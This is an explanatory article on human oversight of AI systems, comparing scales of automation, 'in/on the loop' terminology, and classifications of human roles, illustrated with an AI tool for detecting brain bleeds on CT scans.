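# Human oversight of AI systems: its kinds, the interventions it allows, and its relation to accountability and responsibility

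## Basic terms and the first scales of human involvement

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the work of watching an AI system in use and stepping in when it might cause harm. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Since the 1950s, engineers and psychologists in naval fire control, aviation, undersea robotics and nuclear power have asked what a person should do when a machine does most of the work. Their scales and catchphrases, of which "human in the loop" is the best known, are now applied to AI too, and different fields use them in conflicting ways. Who controls a system, who is to blame when it fails and who must answer for it are separate questions, and appointing an overseer does not settle them, though people tend to talk as though it did.

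### One scan, several roles

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates doing a task from overseeing it, using the example of an AI tool that looks for bleeding on computed tomography (CT) scans of the head. The tool highlights suspect regions on each scan and gives a score for the probability of a haemorrhage. Radiologists or emergency clinicians do the task by looking at the tool's flags, reading the images and deciding under time pressure what the patient needs. A senior radiologist provides oversight by auditing their decisions, and a clinical safety officer does so by watching the tool for drift, a change in its accuracy over time.

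A company develops and supplies the tool, and a hospital uses it under its own authority. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, follow the AI Act in calling the company the provider and the hospital the deployer. The patient, whom a mistake would hurt most, has no part in running the tool.

Oversight is the assigned human work of monitoring an AI system in use and intervening to reduce its risks. An intervention is a human act that stops, changes, replaces or redirects what the system does or what its output leads to. Control is the power to start, constrain, change or stop what the system does. Responsibility covers several relations between a person and an outcome or task, including having a duty, having caused something, and being open to praise or blame. Accountability, roughly as the political scientist Mark Bovens defined it, is a relation in which an actor must explain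 and justify its conduct to a forum that can question it, judge it and impose consequences.

Now suppose the tool gives a low score to a scan that does show a small bleed, the radiologist on duty agrees with the score, and the patient goes home. The senior radiologist and the safety officer had oversight, though neither saw the scan that night. The radiologist on duty was best placed to intervene in time and could have overruled the score. Much of the control lay with the company's engineers, who determined how the tool turns an image into a score, and with the hospital, which we can suppose chose the score at which a flag appears. Responsibility is harder to assign. The radiologist had a duty to read the image, the engineers may have caused the error, and it is not obvious that anyone deserves blame. The hospital might be accountable to a regulator and the radiologist to a professional board,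 and either could have to explain their actions without having done anything wrong.

One person can hold several of these positions, so a job title is a poor guide to whether someone is doing the task or overseeing it. In a small clinic, the doctor who reads the scan may also be the only overseer. As an example of real-time oversight, Gaube and colleagues describe a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-generated report for a specific patient.

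### Monitoring and intervening

The definition of oversight above condenses one from a week-long seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in the summer of 2025, where researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law tried to agree on what they were studying. In the version that Gaube and colleagues published, human oversight is a "deliberate" activity that people carry out to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. It requires one or more people to do two things.

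Overseers monitor a system by checking its behaviour and outputs, one by one or in bulk, against a benchmark such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. For example, the safety officer compares a month of flags with the final diagnoses. Overseers also intervene when monitoring reveals a risk. The seminar's list of interventions includes correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, escalating a decision, and retraining or redesigning the system. An overseer therefore needs enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough causal influence to act on it. A safety officer who sees the tool's accuracy fall but cannot get anyone to switch it off lacks that influence.

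Gaube and colleagues take "deliberate" in the working definition to mean that an organisation has designated people for the role, trained them and given them a place in its structure. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the seminar's official report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, records a talk by Motahhare Eslami on "everyday oversight", in which ordinary users investigate algorithmic failures and call them out in public. Such users sometimes find harms that formal audits miss, but they are not overseers under the working definition because nobody assigned them the work. The report likewise does not count patients who use a mental health chatbot as oversight personnel. This seems the right choice for judging whether a hospital has met its obligations, though it leaves a useful activity without a name.

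The definition also requires that oversight aim to reduce risk, but not that it succeed. A senior radiologist who audits conscientiously but never catches an error is still overseeing, though perhaps badly. The seminar's participants would judge effectiveness separately, by how much oversight lowers the likelihood and severity of harm.

The two seminar documents differ slightly on when oversight happens. Langer and colleagues describe it as "typically at runtime", that is, while the system is operating. Gaube and colleagues also count retraining and redesign among the interventions, and these usually happen separately from any single decision.

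### Ten levels of automation

Long before this, engineers had tried to measure how much of a job a machine takes over. Most later scales descend from one in Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. At the time, divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could build a robot that could do unfamiliar jobs on the seabed alone. The practical course was to have a person perceive and plan while a computer carried out stretches of the work, an arrangement Sheridan and Verplank called supervisory control. One system then under development at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology let an operator record the steps for taking a nut off a bolt, start the mechanical arm and watch it work. The operator could take back control of the arm at any moment by pulling on a control stick or pressing a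 stop button.

Sheridan and Verplank distinguished ten levels, according to how much the operator hands over to the computer. The table roughly follows the wording in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000) by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, which differs slightly from the original.

| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the human |
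|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing and acting |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accepting or rejecting it, and acting |
| 5 | Suggests one option and carries it out on approval | Approving or refusing |
| 6 | Carries out its choice after a limited delay | Vetoing within the delay |
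| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Learning of the action afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human on request | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and itself selects whether to inform the human | Learning of the action, or not |
| 10 | Decides and acts without reference to the human | Nothing |

The scale mixes several distinctions. Levels 1 to 4 differ in how far the computer narrows the choice, levels 5 and 6 in what happens if the human does nothing, and levels 7 to 9 only in what the computer tells the human. The order is still plausible, and it gave designers a way to discuss the wide range of systems between a manual tool and a robot.

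Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens saw a different defect, which is that one number cannot describe a system that automates some parts of a job and leaves others alone. They split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Each can have a high or low level of automation independently of the rest. (The ten-point list fits choosing and acting best. For the two information functions they spoke more loosely of a range from low to high.)

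The CT tool shows why separating the functions is useful. Suppose two hospitals use the same product. In both, the software automatically collects every new head scan from the image archive, so the acquisition of information is highly automated. Analysis is too, since the tool marks suspect regions and computes a score before a doctor opens the file. The hospitals differ in how far they automate the last two functions, choice and action. At one, the tool suggests that a scan is urgent and the radiologist decides which to read next, so choice is at level 4. The radiologist also reorders the reading list by hand, so action is at level 1. At the other, the software moves flagged scans to the top of the list and then notifies the radiologist, which puts both choice and action at about level 7.

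A doctor makes the diagnosis in both places, and both could accurately be called "AI-assisted radiology". But they differ in what happens when the tool misses a bleed. If a person orders the list, the scan keeps its usual place, and the person may move it up because of a note about the patient's symptoms. If the software orders the list, it puts the scan below every flagged one, without anyone having decided that it should.

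### In, on, out of and over the loop

Outside engineering, most people who discuss oversight use looser terms built on the word "loop". In control theory, a loop is a cycle in which a system measures its state, compares it with a target and adjusts. In *Human Where?*, Anderson and Fort (2022) searched old technical reports and traced the phrase "human in the loop" to work on missile fire control in the 1950s. The earliest exact use they found was in a 1958 Naval Research Laboratory report.

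Those early papers treated the human as a component. Henry Birmingham and Franklin Taylor, writing in 1954, noticed that operators adapt to whatever equipment they have. This helped designers, since a person could make up for a bad design, but it also made the system hard to model, since no fixed formula described the person. Birmingham and Taylor advised making the operator's part as simple as possible, ideally no more complex than "that of a simple amplifier". They also recognised that a person might watch the machine for safety, but treated this as a separate role. The idea that a human in the loop is there to protect people from the system came later, and Anderson and Fort think that using one name for both roles has always been awkward.

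The phrase then spread and gained other meanings. By the late 1980s it could mean a simulation with a live human participant, and by the early 1990s a person who trains a machine-learning algorithm. "Out of the loop" was already a catchphrase in 1963, when Joseph Shea, who managed the Apollo programme, complained that arguments about it often came down to semantics. "On the loop" is newer, and the earliest use Anderson and Fort found, from 2000, concerns touch devices for exploring virtual museum objects. By 2011 researchers used it for people who monitor the automated planning of drone missions.

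That last sense is close to the supervisor in Sheridan's theory. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) summarises the supervisor's role as planning the task, teaching it to the computer, monitoring the execution, intervening when necessary and learning from the result.

Singh and Szajnfarber (2023) illustrate the difference between "in the loop" and "on the loop" with the Patriot, an American air and missile defence system. The operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode, where the system fires only if the operator authorises the engagement, and on the loop in automatic mode, where it fires unless the operator overrides it. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control (2023)*, approval suits decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, while supervision suits decisions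 that come faster than a person can make them. A human is out of the loop when the system acts independently, perhaps after some initial guidance. One possible reason is that regular communication is impossible.

In 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI brought this vocabulary into policy with ethics guidelines that described three ways of achieving human oversight. The guidelines define "in the loop" as a human being able to intervene in every decision cycle of the system. "On the loop" means that a human can intervene during the design cycle and monitor the system's operation. The third term, "in command", was new to AI and much broader. It covers overseeing the system's overall activity, including its social and legal effects, and "the ability to decide when and how to use the system".

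These definitions differ from the Patriot ones. An operator who can veto every launch in automatic mode can intervene in every decision cycle, so that operator is in the loop by the expert group's definition but on the loop by Singh and Szajnfarber's. Readers told that a system has "a human in the loop" therefore still need to find out whether it can act without that human.

Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *Preposition Salad*, argue that inconsistent use of terms such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" leaves it unclear what kind of oversight people mean, and propose a framework with in, on, over, along and under. "Over the loop" matters most for oversight. Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as humans having power over the system's goals and constraints. The hospital committee that decides which patients the CT tool may be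 used on would fit this description. However, Singapore's 2020 model governance framework had already used "human-over-the-loop" for what others call on the loop.

| Term | Usual meaning | A rival meaning |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The system does not act without a human contribution | A human can intervene in every decision cycle (EU expert group) |
| On the loop | The system acts by default and a human can override it | A human intervenes in the design cycle and monitors operation (EU expert group) |
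| Out of the loop | The system acts independently | A human nominally in charge has stopped following events |
| Over the loop | A human sets goals and constraints | The same as on the loop (Singapore, 2020) |
| In command | A human oversees all the system's activity and decides on its use | Command of people by people (military usage) |

Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection to the phrase "human in the loop". In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, they argue that the label is wrong for many systems that carry it, because the human runs the process and the AI supports the human. They would call this "AI in the loop", and they worry that researchers who miss the distinction test the model's accuracy and neglect the expert whose judgement shapes the result. Their description seems to fit the first of the two hospitals above. That hospital would learn little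 from a trial of the scoring software alone about how many bleeds its radiologists will miss.

### Levels for AI agents

AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using software tools, have prompted new scales. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) reverses the older scales by naming each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to work without user involvement, and treats this as a design decision separate from what the agent is able to do. For example, a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must ask the user before each step.

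Only the level varies in this example. The same model, with the same tools and on the same computer, receives the same request to help the user understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

When the user is an operator, the agent does none of the planning. It suggests search queries when the user opens a browser, summarises a report on request, and completes lines of code. A user who is a collaborator gets a draft plan and can edit it directly, divide the work with the agent, and take over the agent's share at any time. A user who is a consultant has less control. The agent plans and carries out the work, asks the user for preferences and expertise, and accepts comments. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may not be able to take control or freely edit the output.

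The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck or needs approval, for example at a login page or to confirm a report format it has already selected. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC) (2026)* has already adopted the five levels of Feng and colleagues, which it traces back to Sheridan and Verplank through the standard levels of driving automation. It calls for stricter governance at the higher levels. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering (2026)* defines its own five levels and maps them onto Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale. The loop terms also remain in use. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent (2026)* reports human approval in 36 percent of a public collection of specifications for coding agents that run in repeated cycles, mostly where an action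 is destructive, financial, external or affects a live system.

The same label can describe the AI's role on one scale and the human's on another. *Defining AI Agents (2026)* compares the levels of Feng and colleagues with an earlier scale by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues. In the earlier scale, "consultant" is a modest level at which the AI contributes only when a human calls on it, whereas for Feng and colleagues the user is the consultant and the agent leads.

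Their scale is also limited as a measure of human oversight, because Feng and colleagues count whoever issues the initial request as the user, and that may be another AI agent. An agent at the lowest level of autonomy, with an operator directing its every step, could therefore be working with no person involved.

### What the levels leave out

All these scales rank how much the machine does. The main criticism is that the rankings capture little of what the human understands or can change, and oversight depends on both. Suppose the CT tool drafts a report and files it once a radiologist approves, which is level 5. It stays at level 5 whether the radiologist opens the images, has the patient's earlier scans and takes ten minutes, or sees only a score and a button and has thirty cases waiting. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems with their approver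 role, but the role keeps the same number when it happens.

Feng and colleagues point out that agents at different levels can also carry similar risks. They give the example of a safety test that checks whether an agent can earn money on its own. An agent at the top level passes, and one at the approver level fails because it stops to ask, but the second is about as risky as the first if its user would simply click "approve".

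Their proposed test of autonomy has a related problem, because it measures how much help the agent needs rather than how much power the user has. Evaluators would first run the agent alone, then add user involvement round by round until it succeeds. The least involvement that suffices would set the agent's level. An agent that can finish unaided would therefore count as fully autonomous even if its designers let the user take over at any time.

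Human-factors researchers have long known that a person can have a formal role in controlling a system without grasping what is happening. They often use "out of the loop" to describe the person's state. A 2018 definition for automated vehicles, which Anderson and Fort quote, includes a driver who physically controls the car but is not monitoring the road. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload (1999)* discusses intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved and reduce such problems, and treats operators' awareness as something to measure at each level.

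The older scales are best defended as a starting point for describing a system. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens did not treat any level as good or bad in itself. They told designers to choose a level first by its effects on the operator's workload, awareness and skill, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors. Problems arise when a policy or product label gives only the level.

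Baum and Laux object to the structure of the ten-point scale, a problem that better measurement of the operator would not solve. At level 5 the computer acts only if a person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless a person objects in time. If the radiologist has stepped out of the room, the report stays a draft at level 5 but goes into the patient's record at level 6. Baum and Laux regard this as a change in the kind of causal role the human has, although on the scale it looks like one more step.

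## Classifying oversight by what the human contribution changes

Baum and Laux base their classification on this difference between waiting for approval and waiting for an objection. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, base theirs on the theory of computation. Both classify oversight by what the human's contribution changes rather than by the human's position in the process. Baum and Laux ask whether the system could produce any result without the person, while Chiodo and colleagues ask whether the person can affect what the result is. The two accounts conflict over one of the most common forms of human involvement, a button for accepting or rejecting what the system proposes.

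The two classifications keep the "loop" terms and tie them to exact conditions, but one could also drop the terms altogether. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that a control loop returns to where it began, whereas a program that scores loan applications has no such return path. Also, people who ask a colleague to keep them "in the loop" want information and seldom expect to act on it, so the phrase can suggest control when the human is only kept informed. Wilson and colleagues call the result "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, because the label makes a product look safe without any account of what the human does.

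### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux consider a person to be in the loop of a decision process if the process cannot effectively produce an output without that person's contribution. They call this role constitutive and liken it to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default, but the person can prevent, modify or override that output, or change the process itself. They call this role corrective and liken it to a switch.

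"By default" refers here to the default causal chain, which is the course events take when nobody outside the process intervenes. At the hospital where software orders the reading list, the default chain runs from the scan to the score to a place on the list. A radiologist who moves an unflagged scan to the top starts a different chain. Because the radiologist can do this, they are on the loop even on a night when nobody changes the list.

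Under these definitions, approval (level 5) is a gate and a timed veto (level 6) is a switch, so they differ in kind. Lengthening the veto period from ten seconds to ten hours would give the person more time to think, but the veto would still be a switch.

A person on the loop can still be necessary for a particular result. Suppose the software files reports automatically, and a radiologist catches one and rewrites it. That report would not exist in its final form without the radiologist, just as if their signature had been required. Baum and Laux therefore separate a person's role in the process from their role in one outcome. Someone in the loop of the process is necessary for every output, while someone on the loop is necessary only for the outputs they alter. A record of one correction is therefore not enough to identify which arrangement the hospital has, because that depends on what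 would have happened to all the other reports without the radiologist.

A good overseer often watches and rightly leaves the system alone. In those cases, the overseer makes no causal difference to the output. Baum and Laux still see value in the watching, because the overseer would have stopped a defective output, a safeguard that an unwatched system lacks.

Their main example is a self-driving vehicle that needs the driver's confirmation before it changes lanes, which puts the driver in the loop for lane changes. The vehicle also picks its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it, so the driver is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, so the driver has no meaningful real-time role in it. But a driver who can adjust the braking system's sensitivity, or the distance at which it reacts, exercises anticipatory oversight by setting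 limits before the vehicle acts.

Whether a human counts as in the loop depends on where one draws the boundary of the process, as Baum and Laux accept. If the process is the whole trip, the driver is in the loop merely for having entered a destination, since the vehicle would otherwise go nowhere. A manufacturer's claim that there is a human in the loop therefore means little until it is clear which decision the claim is about.

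### Independent and dependent judgement

Baum and Laux add a second dimension because two people in the same causal role can think in very different ways. Human and machine are complementary if each forms a judgement separately, and hybrid if the person's judgement depends partly on how the system represents the case. The test is whether the person could in principle have reached the same judgement by independent means, which Baum and Laux treat as a matter of degree. Either kind of thinking can occur in either causal role, which gives four combinations.

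| | Complementary: judgement formed independently | Hybrid: judgement formed through the system |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | A judge who must decide on parole weighs a reoffending score alongside the case and the law | A surgeon operates with a display that lays AI tissue classifications over the view of the body |
| On the loop | An operator watches warehouse robots on a dashboard and steps in when their own assessment calls for it | An intensive-care clinician corrects an early-warning system that has shaped their sense of which patients are in danger |

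The surgeon must act for the operation to proceed, and sees boundaries between tissues that would be invisible without the display. The intensive-care case is less obvious. The system produces alerts on its own, and the clinician can override its priorities or adjust its alarm thresholds, so the clinician's role is corrective. But after long use, the clinician has come to recognise danger in the patterns that the system's models pick out, and still does so even when overruling the system. Baum and Laux consider this combination precarious, because an overseer needs some independence from the system and this clinician has lost part of it. If the system misses a pattern of decline, the clinician may have stopped noticing it too.

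The test is rather lenient because it concerns what a person could have concluded in principle. A judge who follows the score every time may still count as judging independently if the judge could have reached the same view from the case file. Yet Baum and Laux themselves cite work by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which algorithmic risk assessments changed people's decisions, and in some cases made them worse or less fair, even though those people formally had the authority to decide.

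### The human as an oracle

Chiodo and colleagues start from the oracle machine, an imaginary device. It is a program that follows fixed rules, except that at certain points it can write down a question and instantly receive an answer from an outside source, called the "oracle". The rules do not specify where the answer comes from. Theorists use the device to work out what a program could compute if it were given answers to questions it cannot settle alone.

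Here the oracle is a human who supplies answers to the developer's program. The human need not be right or consistent, or even the same person each time. Chiodo and colleagues allow for someone who picks a moral outlook each morning by tossing a coin. The model captures the position of a developer who cannot predict the answers and has to write a program that can use any of them.

Chiodo and colleagues define a "real query" to a person as one where different answers send the program down different paths, and those paths do not all have the same set of possible outputs. A program that asks for an opinion and then ignores it has not made a real query. The person can also reply with an emergency stop, which ends the run with no output, but this option alone does not make a query real.

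Whether a query is real can depend on the questions around it. Suppose a program has to guess a number *n*, the sum of two unknown whole numbers *m* and *k*. Asking whether *m* is even rules out no value of *n*, because *k* is still unknown. If the program then asks whether *k* is even, the answer determines whether *n* is even, so that query is real. Without the question about *m*, the question about *k* would have ruled out nothing either.

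Counting real queries yields three setups:

- In trivial monitoring, there are none. Unless the person stops it, the program gives the same output whoever the person is. In mathematical terms it computes a total function, one that has an output for every input, without human help.
- In endpoint action, there is exactly one, and it comes last. The program hands over to the person, whose answer is the final output. This corresponds to a many-one reduction, a way of solving one problem by turning it into a single question about another and passing on the answer unchanged.
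- In involved interaction, there are several, perhaps with no limit fixed in advance, and the program computes between them. This corresponds to a Turing reduction, which allows any number of questions and any use of the answers.

A many-one reduction cannot alter the oracle's answer, which is a serious restriction. The halting problem, for example, is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. With an oracle for the opposite problem, whether the program runs forever, one can solve it by asking a single question and reversing the answer. This is a Turing reduction, but no many-one reduction exists, because no rephrasing of the question makes the unreversed answer correct. Chiodo and colleagues mention the example but leave open when the distinction matters for human oracles. They also set aside intermediate cases, such as a system that takes one answer from a person and then computes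 further, to study the extremes.

Their example is a route planner. In trivial monitoring, the driver enters a start and a destination, and the program offers one route, which the driver can take or ignore. In endpoint action, the program offers several routes, perhaps the fastest, the most fuel-efficient and one that regularly passes fuel stations, and the driver chooses. In involved interaction, the driver might say only that they want to visit their sibling. The program asks when they are travelling, when they need to arrive, what they have to bring and whether anyone is coming along, and each answer can affect the next question. It might then suggest taking the train, travelling on a day closer to the sibling's birthday, or staying at home because of the weather.

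Now suppose the planner asks a fixed series of 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver will accept a long gap between fuel stations. In computational terms, this is nearly equivalent to working out a route for every possible combination of answers and letting the driver pick one at the end. But there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations, and a driver who spent one second on each would need about twelve days without a break. Answering 20 questions takes a few minutes, and each involves only one comparison.

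The list is possible only because the number of questions is limited. If each answer can prompt more questions without limit, nobody can write a finite list beforehand, and involved interaction can then do things that a choice at the end cannot. In most practical cases, how many questions the driver is willing to answer probably matters more than this theoretical difference. Chiodo and colleagues similarly warn that people do not behave like abstract oracles.

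### The accept-or-reject button

Suppose the CT tool drafts a report that the radiologist cannot edit. The radiologist can only accept the report, which files it, or reject it, which discards it.

Baum and Laux count this radiologist as in the loop. Even if the draft already exists, it has no effect until someone signs it off, so the sign-off is a gate "however routine" it is. Chiodo and colleagues count the same radiologist as trivially monitoring. In their view, there is no real query, because accepting passes on the machine's text and rejecting produces no output. They equate this setup with a human on the loop who can only stop the process.

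Baum and Laux are right that it matters what happens when the human overseer is absent. If a radiologist is away, reports are delayed under an approval rule but go out unread under a veto rule, and these dangers call for different precautions. Counting real queries does not distinguish the two rules, since under both the radiologist can only let a report through or stop it.

Chiodo and colleagues are right that it matters what the radiologist can do about a mistake. If the tool misses a bleed, this radiologist can withhold the report but cannot add the bleed to it. The definition of a gate covers both this radiologist and a colleague at another hospital who writes every report from scratch, because each hospital would have no reports without its radiologist. The definition is therefore little help in determining whether human judgement shapes the diagnosis.

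The two classifications are best used together because each measures something the other leaves out. Chiodo and colleagues also count uninvited interventions as queries, so an optional correction can be a real query.

| | The person can only pass or stop the output | The person can change the output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing takes effect without the person | The report is filed only if the radiologist clicks "accept" | The radiologist must choose among several drafts |
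| The output takes effect unless the person acts | The report files itself after ten minutes unless the radiologist blocks it | The report files itself after ten minutes unless the radiologist rewrites it |

"Trivial" is a misleading word for some of the cases on the left. An operator of the Patriot missile system in semi-automatic mode who can only authorise or refuse a proposed engagement meets the definition of trivial monitoring, yet the operator's answer determines whether a missile is fired. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that the power to stop a machine is a crucial safety role, and their label concerns only the computation. But the label relies heavily on treating a stop as "no output", so one has to know what follows a refusal before classifying the human's role. When a radiologist discards a draft, someone still has to make the diagnosis, but when a bank clerk rejects a program's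 proposal to grant a loan and the applicant gets nothing, the rejection is itself a decision.

A button that can only stop the system has an advantage over a fuller power to correct it, because the person using it need only recognise that something has gone wrong. Correction requires someone who can do the task as well as the machine. Chiodo and colleagues examine three design patterns for human involvement in deployed systems, taken from a 2024 article by Jakob Andersen and Walid Maalej, and note that none of them lets the person abort a task instead of correcting it.

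Neither classification can establish from the design alone whether anyone reads the report before clicking. Baum and Laux acknowledge that someone can be in the loop and provide no meaningful oversight. Chiodo and colleagues try to account for actual behaviour using the case of SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. SCHUFA sent scores to banks, which formally made the lending decisions, so the setup looked like endpoint action. But the banks relied on the scores so heavily that they were merely passing them on, and Chiodo and colleagues conclude that the setup had reverted to trivial monitoring.

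This is a sensible description of the banks, but it stretches the definition. A query is real if different answers would lead to different outputs, and a bank that always follows the score could still have answered differently. As a remedy, Chiodo and colleagues propose having the program ask the bank several questions along the way, such as whether the applicant's postcode is relevant, or what should stand in for a missing credit history. A bank cannot answer these with a routine approval. It could still answer them by a fixed rule, as Chiodo and colleagues concede, and a badly designed program could ignore or invert the answers. They add that it is easy to show that a human is present, but that showing the human's part could not be reduced to something simpler takes a deep analysis of the whole computation.

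### Distance or involvement

The disagreement over one button is part of a larger one about what an overseer should be. Baum and Laux define an overseer much as the Dagstuhl seminar did, but they hold that the role is always corrective. In their view, an overseer can step in without taking part in every decision, and the process can run without one. Someone the process needs in order to run is part of it, and they doubt that such a person can easily keep a critical distance from it.

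Chiodo and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that the setups with the most potential for safety and reliability are those that rely most on human input. They show mathematically that if the human is fixed and the designer can vary the program, involved interaction can solve every problem that endpoint action can, as well as some that it can't. They also argue that each real query forces the program to express an intermediate step in terms a person can understand, which breaks one large black box into several smaller ones, though it may become harder to say who was responsible for the result. A person who sees these steps can bring their own values to the process and may notice trouble early, for example when a credit program's query concerns something that should play no part in the assessment.

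The mathematical argument establishes what an ideal arrangement could do with a given person's answers, but not that a tired person will give good ones. Chiodo and colleagues recognise that long interaction causes fatigue, that biases can build up from one question to the next, and that many small exchanges may barely change the result. The other classification reveals a further difficulty. The program selects the questions and their order, so a clinician who answers twenty of them has considered the patient's case as the program has framed it. Baum and Laux observe that hybrid thinking tends to accompany in-the-loop roles, because these involve the sustained engagement that produces it. More involvement may therefore reduce the independence that makes the overseer's second opinion worth having.

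Overseeing a process from a distance also has drawbacks. Baum and Laux draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 analysis of the "ironies of automation" to argue that watching a process demands constant vigilance without the engagement that comes from taking part. Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, argue that monitoring is a structurally weak safeguard because people pay less attention as a system becomes more reliable. They propose giving humans authority at steps that the procedure cannot skip. Their example is a form of text analysis in which researchers sort material into categories. One AI agent may propose categories, but a human has to define the vocabulary of the field, decide on each change to the categories and have them tested in discussion with other people before a second agent can apply them. Humans determine the content of these steps and do much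 more than accept or reject what the AI proposes. Lehle and Kaesmayr have not tested whether the design improves anyone's work.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month study of corrective oversight, in which eight university tutors oversaw an AI learning assistant used by 159 statistics students. Each tutor reviewed at least five anonymised conversations a week and gave feedback on the assistant's behaviour. The students received the assistant's answers whether or not a tutor reviewed them, so the tutors' role was purely corrective. But the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before using it, and used it only once to update the assistant. The tutors found the work repetitive and did not know whether their interventions mattered. Changes to the interface made the task more stimulating but did not remove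 this uncertainty, which Faas and colleagues attribute to the lack of a closed loop from the tutors' feedback to the assistant and the students. The case illustrates that a person can have a corrective role but little means of correcting the system, though a study of eight tutors on one course cannot show how common this is.

Some of the dispute is about words, since Chiodo and colleagues use "oversight" for almost any human part in a running system. The rest of the dispute matters when experts are scarce. A hospital with a spare hour of a radiologist's time could use it for more careful reading alongside the tool or for an independent audit of past cases. More careful reading seems better if the doctors on duty would recognise the tool's errors given more time. If they have come to miss the same errors as the tool, only someone not involved in the readings is likely to notice.

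### One person in both roles

Often the person in the loop is also the only available overseer, which Baum and Laux call role duality. In their example, a vehicle's driver is in the loop for the destination, which the vehicle cannot set, and on the loop for the driving itself. They insist that the roles remain distinct even when one person has both.

This is easy to accept for the driver, because choosing a destination and supervising the steering are separate processes. It is harder to accept for the accept-or-reject button. The same radiologist completes the process by accepting a report and does an overseer's job by refusing a faulty one, with the same button and for the same output. Gaube and colleagues count a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report as overseeing in real time. Baum and Laux would presumably say that this radiologist acts in two capacities. That keeps the definitions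 consistent, but the hospital cannot observe in which capacity the radiologist is acting at a given click.

Running a process can make a person worse at overseeing it. They know the process well, which helps them spot errors, but they may have an interest in getting through the work and may have learned to rely on the machine. Users of AI agents are constantly in this position. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a user who wants a task done and must also authorise the agent's actions, check its accuracy, judge whether its steps are safe and foresee their consequences. After repeated requests for permission, users develop "approval fatigue" and stop checking closely what they approve. Each request is a gate, so adding gates can reduce the scrutiny each one gets. The paper also cites research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan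 as a faithful guide to what it would do, and so checked the agent against its own account of itself.

Baum and Laux propose two remedies. An organisation can add an independent overseer who reviews patterns across many decisions and has no part in making them. It can also design the system to show where the operator's judgement differs from an independent benchmark. For the CT tool, this might mean mixing in old scans with a known diagnosis and showing radiologists which ones they got wrong. Baum and Laux concede that these remedies reduce the tension without removing it. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in deliberate friction at important points, and organisations to rotate overseers and train them to recognise fatigue. Someone who runs an agent alone on a home computer has no colleague to rotate with and no independent reviewer, so they depend almost entirely on what the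 developer has built into the interface.

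## Classifying oversight by timing, layer and purpose

Someone who runs an AI agent alone can still do part of an overseer's work before the agent starts or after it finishes, so researchers also classify oversight by when it happens. Two other classifications, by the overseer's organisational position and by what the overseer is meant to achieve, matter more in organisations, where several people share the work.

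### Before, during and after a decision

The corrective role that Baum and Laux describe takes three forms, which differ in timing. In synchronous oversight, a person watches the system as it runs and can step in at once. In asynchronous oversight, a person reviews its behaviour periodically, perhaps through daily logs or a weekly audit, and corrects how it will behave in future. In anticipatory oversight, a person sets limits in advance on what the system may do and revises them later.

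Only synchronous oversight can change a decision while it is being made. Suppose the CT tool files its reports automatically and one of them misses a bleed. A radiologist watching at the time can rewrite the report before anyone relies on it. A senior radiologist who finds the miss in next week's audit can have the tool adjusted for later patients and call this patient back, but by then the hospital has already sent the patient home. A committee might have prevented the error by barring the tool from certain kinds of scan, but if its rules did not cover this scan, they cannot correct the report.

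Baum and Laux count a check as synchronous if it happens before the report takes effect, regardless of how much time passes. If the hospital holds the day's reports until someone has checked the whole batch, the check is synchronous even though hours may pass. A reviewer who reads a report one minute after the ward has acted on it is too late for the check to be synchronous.

Baum and Laux use three features to distinguish anticipatory oversight from design, which also limits what a system will do later. Anticipatory oversight takes place while the provider has the system in operation, it concerns one particular setting, and, most importantly, the person can see how the system behaves and revise the limits. A threshold that the supplier fixes permanently is therefore part of design, while a hospital that reconsiders the threshold every few months in light of its own missed bleeds is exercising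 anticipatory oversight. The hospital's threshold is also the product of an asynchronous review, and in practice anticipatory oversight and asynchronous review will often be hard to tell apart.

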